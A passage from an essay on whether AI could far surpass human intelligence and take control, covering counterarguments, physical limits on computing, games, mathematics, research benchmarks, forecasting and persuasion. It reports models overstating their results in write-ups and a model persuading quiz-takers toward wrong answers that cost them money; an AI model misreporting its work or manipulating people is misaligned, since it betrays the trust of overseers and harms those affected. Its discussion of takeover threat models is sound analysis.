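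Kelly's fifth counter-claim is that intelligence is only one factor in progress. Experiments take time however clever the thinker is, so a large lead in thinking may produce a smaller lead in results. Ord's minimum generation time puts a similar limit on AI research. These delays slow people too, so they don't cancel a machine's lead, but they may give people more time to notice it and respond.

*The Power of Intelligence* argues that even unlimited cognitive ability would not bring unlimited skill in dealing with the world, partly because there are limits to how well anyone can predict a human brain. This is a reason to doubt that a machine could control people like puppets. However, ordinary persuasion does not require precise predictions, and a machine might become much better at it than any person.

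Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, questions whether intelligence brings power at all. ("X-risk" means existential risk, which includes human extinction.) She argues that people are powerful mainly because they share discoveries and build on them over generations. A genius in the Stone Age might struggle all day to get a pot of water, while a person of average intelligence today can order drinks from across the ocean. The Manhattan Project took 100,000 people several years, even with the brilliant mathematician John von Neumann working on it. A machine somewhat cleverer than one person would still fall far short of a whole society.

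If Grace is right, the chimpanzee case is less alarming than it looks, because much of our advantage over chimpanzees comes from accumulated culture. But she thinks AI systems would probably be better than people at absorbing humanity's knowledge and at working together. She also mentions an exception to her rule. If the hardest problem in a field is just beyond the best human, a machine only slightly better than that person could solve it and surpass all of humanity at that task.

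According to Grace, much depends on how much thinking AI systems do in total. Systems that together were slightly more capable than von Neumann probably could not take over the world, but systems as capable as a million human civilisations probably could.

She also doubts that intelligence usually outweighs other advantages. People with an IQ of 130 earn roughly $6,000 to $18,500 a year more than people of average IQ, which is far short of domination. Money, allies and a reputation for honesty also bring power, and people could deny these to machines. People will also have their own AI tools, which may narrow the gap. Her observation that elephants do not rule over gnats is less persuasive, because elephants would gain little by doing so.

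Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), think that even a modest lead could be enough. *How smart could a superintelligence get?*, on the book's website, argues that a machine might gain a decisive advantage by being much better than humans in only one or two dimensions. Human groups have often dominated others through relatively small advantages in science, technology and planning, as the Spanish conquistadors did, though their brains were no different from those of the people they conquered.

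The conquest of Mexico supports both sides. Hernán Cortés had only a few hundred Spaniards at first, but he also had thousands of local allies, and smallpox killed many of his opponents. That fits Grace's view that power depends on much more than intelligence. It also shows that a small group can overcome a large society by recruiting some of its members, and a machine might do the same.

Even a powerful machine would be a threat only if its goals conflicted with ours. Russell argues for that conflict separately, on the grounds that a safe objective is hard to choose. Grace replies that most goals give little practical reason to seize control of everything. For example, ruling the universe might help her find good romance, but it would take so much effort that she never considers it. Taking over might be much easier for a machine, though she thinks how much easier is an open empirical question.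 She also thinks AI systems trained on human examples might end up with values close enough to ours to be acceptable.

Grace's last comparison is with corporations, which already do things no individual could, have goals that differ from the public's, and seek power. People mostly keep the resulting problems under control. Defenders of the case for danger can answer that corporations consist of people, who can refuse orders or report wrongdoing, whereas a machine might need no human cooperation. Grace accepts that differences like this could matter, but says the case for danger must then state them explicitly. She considers existential risk from AI a reasonable concern, but doesn't see how anyone could think it overwhelmingly likely.

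## How far above people the limit lies

Kelly asked why people could not already be at the maximum. Agreeing that intelligence has a limit does not settle this question. In his article on the experts who dismiss the danger, Russell puts the burden of proof on those who think people are at the maximum. He asks what evidence there could be that no physically possible arrangement of atoms outperforms the human brain.

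Kelly's suggestion would be very hard to prove, because nobody can examine every arrangement of atoms, but it is easier to disprove, at least for one task at a time. If a machine does better than the best people ever have, the limit for that task is at least as high as the machine's result. We learn much less from a machine that does worse than people, because the limit could still be anywhere above human performance.

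The brain's history gives some indirect evidence that the limit lies above people. *Plenty of Room Above Us* calls the human level an accident of evolution, which had to work within biological constraints such as the size of the skull. Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, adds that evolution could not redesign the brain from scratch. It would be a coincidence if such a process had stopped exactly at the limit. But evolution does sometimes reach a physical limit, as with the cells in the human eye that respond to a single photon, the smallest possible amount of light.

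### What physics allows

In *Human Compatible*, Russell claims that "physics allows computing devices billions of times more powerful than the human brain". He gives no calculation. To check the claim, we need an estimate of the brain's computing power and a physical limit to compare it with.

Carlsmith consulted more than 30 experts and tried several methods. The method he trusts most starts from the roughly 10^13 to 10^15 signals that cross the brain's synapses, the junctions between neurons, each second. If a computer needs 1 to 100 arithmetic operations to reproduce the effect of each signal, it needs 10^13 to 10^17 operations per second. Carlsmith thinks 10^15 would more likely than not be enough to match the brain, given the right software. He sees a less than 10% chance that a computer would need more than 10^21.

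The highest physical limit comes from quantum mechanics. A system with average energy E needs at least πħ/2E of time to change from one distinguishable state to another, where ħ is the reduced Planck constant. Each logical operation is such a change, so a computer can perform at most 2E/πħ operations per second. Lloyd's *Ultimate physical limits to computation* applies this limit to a one-kilogram computer. Its mass is equivalent to about 9 × 10^16 joules, so it could perform at most about 5 × 10^50 operations per second.

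That is more than 10^35 times Carlsmith's middle figure. One arithmetic operation takes many logical ones, but correcting for this hardly changes such a large gap. However, the computer would have to use its entire mass as energy, and it would be a plasma at hundreds of millions of degrees. Lloyd warns that engineers may never reach his limits.

Heat sets a more practical limit. When a computer erases a bit, two possible states become one, and the lost information ends up in the random motion of nearby molecules. Rolf Landauer showed in 1961 that this releases at least kT ln 2 of energy as heat, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the temperature. At room temperature, that minimum is about 3 × 10^−21 joules. The brain runs on about 20 watts, according to Discover's *The Quest to Build a Silicon Brain*. On 20 watts, a computer at Landauer's limit could erase about 7 × 10^21 bits per second.

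How many brains' worth of computing 20 watts could power depends on how many bits each arithmetic operation erases. *Scenarios and branch points to future machine intelligence* (2023) estimates between N and N log N bits for N-bit numbers, or 32 to 160 bits for 32-bit numbers. Practical circuits erase more, so a cautious assumption is 1,000 to 10,000 bits per operation. On that assumption, 20 watts would be enough for 700 to 7,000 brains' worth of computing.

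Reaching Russell's billions therefore requires a much bigger machine. A data centre that draws one gigawatt, roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor, uses 50 million times as much power as a brain. At Landauer's limit, it could do as much computing as 35 billion to 350 billion brains.

Ordinary chips will not get that close to the limit. Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors*, added up the least energy such chips could use to switch their transistors and charge the wires between them. Their middle estimate of the maximum efficiency is 4.7 × 10^15 four-bit operations per joule. After adjusting for precision, this is about 200 times that of the H100, a leading AI chip of 2023. The estimate could easily be wrong by a factor of five in either direction.

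The table gives the number of brains each kind of computer could match, at 10^15 operations per second for each brain.

| Computer | At 20 watts | At 1 gigawatt |
|---|---|---|
| H100 chips (16-bit operations) | 0.03 | 1.4 million |
| Best possible ordinary chips (4-bit operations) | 94 | 4.7 billion |
| Landauer's limit, 10,000 erasures per operation | 700 | 35 billion |
| Landauer's limit, 1,000 erasures per operation | 7,000 | 350 billion |

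If matching a brain takes 10^17 operations per second, every entry is 100 times smaller, and the best ordinary chips running on a gigawatt match 47 million brains. If it takes 10^21, a gigawatt matches only 35,000 to 350,000 brains, even at Landauer's limit. These figures also leave out cooling, memory and moving data. Carlsmith notes that memory and data movement often limit computers more than arithmetic does.

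Other assumptions make the figures too low. Landauer's limit applies only when a computer loses information. A reversible computer, which could run each of its steps backwards, would avoid that loss. *Energy-Efficient Algorithms* (2016) reports that there is no known fundamental minimum for the energy such a computer would use, though nobody has built a large one.

There could also be many data centres. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, limits the whole planet's computing to 2 × 10^38 operations per year, or nearly 800,000 brains' worth for every person alive. The low end of the model's range, which assumes today's energy consumption and much less efficient chips, is still about 300 brains' worth per person.

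So Russell is right if the brain needs about 10^15 operations per second and the "device" is as big as a data centre. On less favourable assumptions the factor drops to millions or thousands, which still leaves a lot of room. In either case, room for more computing does not imply equal room for more intelligence.

### Why more computing need not mean more intelligence

Extra computing power helps only if the machine has a good way to use it. It adds little, for example, when a planner has to try every combination of choices.

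*From AGI to ASI* makes a similar point about search. More computing power lets a system search through more possible answers, but brute force still fails on almost every problem of practical interest. Progress has come from methods that search more cleverly, for example by learning which moves in a game are worth considering. Running more copies of an AI system doesn't make any one copy more intelligent, although a large, well-organised group of copies might achieve much more than one.

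Walsh argues that speed alone does not bring intelligence, using the example of a dog that thinks faster. Yampolskiy agrees that nobody has taught a dog to play chess but points out that nobody has run the experiment properly. He suggests that a dog with thousands of years to practise might learn to play a decent game, though he admits this is speculation. Walsh's side can answer that a dog's brain may lack the structures it would need.

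Speed would be a large advantage for a machine that could think as well as a person. The website of If Anyone Builds It compares transistors, which can switch billions of times per second, with neurons, which fire about a hundred times per second at most. Even if it took a thousand transistor steps in a row to do the work of one neural signal, the machine would think 10,000 times faster than a person and do a year's thinking in less than an hour. This calculation assumes someone has found the right software, which Carlsmith says may be very hard to create.

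*From AGI to ASI* argues that AI is unlikely to level off at or near human intelligence, at least if we count groups of AI systems working together. The argument rests mainly on advantages that grow with computing power, such as larger working memories and the ability to copy everything one system has learned into another. These are good reasons to expect that AI can surpass people, but only actual results can show by how much.

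### Games

In games, people and machines attempt the same task. Any attentive adult can play tic-tac-toe perfectly. In checkers (draughts), the best people came close to perfect play. Marion Tinsley lost fewer than ten games in 45 years, and in 1992 he beat the program Chinook by four wins to two, with 33 draws. Chinook's developers later solved the game and found that it ends in a draw if neither side makes a mistake, so even a perfect player could have won very few games against someone who erred as rarely as Tinsley.

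Chess is different. Magnus Carlsen's highest rating, 2882, is the best any person has achieved, and the top programs have ratings about 750 points higher. On the Elo scale, a player who leads by d points has an expected score of

1/(1 + 10^(−d/400))

where a win counts as 1 and a draw as half. For d = 750 this is about 0.99. In a match of 100 games, Carlsen could expect two or three draws and no wins.

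The 750-point gap is only a rough estimate, because Carlsen earned his rating against people, the programs earned theirs against one another, and few serious games now connect the two groups. But the programs are certainly stronger. Vladimir Kramnik lost a match to a program running on an ordinary computer in 2006, when he was world champion, and programs have become much stronger since then.

Go had even more room for improvement beyond the best human play. AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol four games to one in 2016. A year later, its successor AlphaGo Zero beat that version of AlphaGo 100 games to none. In 2018 the program Fine Art defeated Ke Jie, then one of the best players in the world, after giving him a two-stone head start. People had studied Go for more than two thousand years, but the leading professionals could not reliably tell how far they were from perfect play. That weakens any argument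 that people must be near a limit because nobody has seen anything better.

A sceptic can point out that in 2023 Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur, won 14 of 15 games against a leading Go program by using a trap that another program had discovered. A machine can play far better than people in normal games and still have blind spots that a person can exploit.

The sceptic can also object that games have fixed rules and a clear winner. AlphaGo Zero learned from about five million games against itself, but nobody can practise running a country or developing a drug five million times. Evidence from more open-ended work is therefore more relevant to Kelly's question.

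### Mathematics and science

The strongest evidence comes from mathematics. The Riemann hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859, tightly limits how far the number of primes below any number can stray from a standard estimate. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof he had found with Claude, the company's AI model. Williams reports in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026) that the proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Independent mathematicians confirmed the proof the next day with several proof-checkers.

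Generations of mathematicians had failed to prove the hypothesis, so this result was beyond what people had managed without AI. Claude's share of the credit is harder to determine. According to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), Alpöge guided the search from a simpler setting to one where two ideas might work together, and Claude made a crucial suggestion late in the argument. Chollet's side could therefore describe Claude as one more tool that extends human ability.

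If so, it is a tool whose work people cannot easily follow. Romero (2026), in *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*, reports that Alpöge's attempt at a readable version of the proof ran to more than 250,000 pages. Someone writing a thousand lines of Lean a day would need over 46 years to write out the proof. Part of the machine's advantage may therefore be its ability to keep working for so long, and there might be a much shorter proof that people could have found.

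Two weeks later, an internal OpenAI model disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, as GeekRadar reported in *OpenAI's four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere* (2026). The conjecture is that any four-dimensional space that matches the ordinary sphere continuously also matches it smoothly. The model's papers construct "exotic" spheres that match it continuously but not smoothly, with a proof of the main result in Lean.

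People might eventually have settled both questions themselves, in which case the machines were only faster. But if that would have taken another century, no mathematician alive today could have reached these results unaided, so in practice there is room above human ability.

Other achievements are better evidence of AI's speed or low cost than of how far it could surpass human ability. *From AGI to ASI* mentions the translation of Bun, a 500,000-line program, from one programming language to another in under two weeks. Human programmers could have done this, but it would have taken them much longer.

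The same is mostly true of the calculations in *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra and colleagues, 2026). *TheoPhysEval* tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on 50 unpublished research problems in theoretical physics, each with a well-defined answer. The model got 49 right, at an average cost of less than $3 each. A leading expert could solve a typical problem in about a day or less, so the test could not show that the model was far better than experts, even if it was. One sign that it was more accurate is that several answers the graders first marked wrong turned out to be right, because the model had found errors in the human solutions.

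*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested something closer to scientific judgement. Claude Opus 5.5 and 24 human experts worked on eight open-ended AI research tasks, deciding which experiments to run and what to conclude from them. The same coding agent ran the experiments for everyone, so fast programming gave the model no advantage. The model was 2.3 times as efficient with experimental compute as the best human attempt on each task.

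This is evidence that the limit lies above the human level, since the model did better by choosing more useful experiments. The margin is far smaller than in chess or Go, and the world's best researchers may not have been among the 24. Jaffe and Sherburn also found that the efficiency of AI models on these tasks had doubled about every three months since December 2025 and showed no sign of levelling off at the human level.

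### Where people still do better

In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Epoch AI (2026) gave two models the harder problem of inventing a training method as good as a recent human one they had not seen. Despite thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Both models overstated their results in their write-ups. Two newer models did better but still fell short, even though the method was not new to them.

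Choosing good experiments is evidently a different skill from having new ideas. If AI systems cannot invent better methods, a self-improving loop will depend on people for them, which supports Kelly's doubts about an explosion. But the test does not show that people are near the limit of invention. The human method beat the models' methods, and nobody knows how much better the best possible method would be.

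*Humanity's First Exam* (2026), by a team at Google, has 544 questions that people find easy, based on questions that some model had answered wrongly. The five best models got 96% to 98% right on a single try. When the team required correct answers across repeated tries and slightly different versions of each question, the average fell to 86%. Most of the errors involved visual perception, where extra reasoning helped much less than it did with text.

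People score close to the maximum on this exam because the team chose questions that people can answer, so no machine could beat them by much. The exam is more useful as a measure of reliability, and it fits Chilson and Schwitzgebel's description of AI as a strange intelligence, which can prove theorems that no person could prove and still misread a simple picture.

### Forecasting and persuasion

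Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make the best case that people are near the limit in work that matters for power. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they accept that machines far surpass people at chess but expect few real-world tasks to be like it. They predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people, especially teams with simple automated tools, at forecasting political events such as elections or at persuading people to act against their own interests.

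They argue that much of the error in forecasting is unavoidable. The usual measure, the Brier score, is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if it doesn't). Suppose an event has a true chance of 70%. A forecaster who says 70% will have an average score of 0.21, and no one can do better without more information. A forecaster who says 60% will average 0.22, so near the limit, even a perfect forecaster scores only slightly better than a good one.

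In October 2025 the best human forecasters still did better than the best language model on ForecastBench, a test run by the Forecasting Research Institute. They scored 0.081 and the model scored 0.101, where lower is better. On the trend at the time, machines would catch up around the end of 2026. Even then, we won't know how much further they could improve, because nobody knows how much of the 0.081 is unavoidable. A machine could also reduce that amount by gathering information that people have missed.

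The evidence on persuasion is less favourable to Narayanan and Kapoor. In *Large Language Models Are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Human Persuaders*, Schoenegger and colleagues (2025) had people take a quiz for money while a chat partner tried to steer them towards right or wrong answers. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model now well behind the best, changed more answers than human persuaders who could earn a bonus for succeeding. It did so even when arguing for wrong answers, which cost the quiz-takers money.

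That is a small case of persuading people against their own interests. However, the human persuaders were not trained professionals, and a wrong quiz answer does much less harm than a bad vote or a lost pension. The experiment shows that it is possible to be more persuasive than ordinary people, but not how much more persuasive than the best human persuaders.
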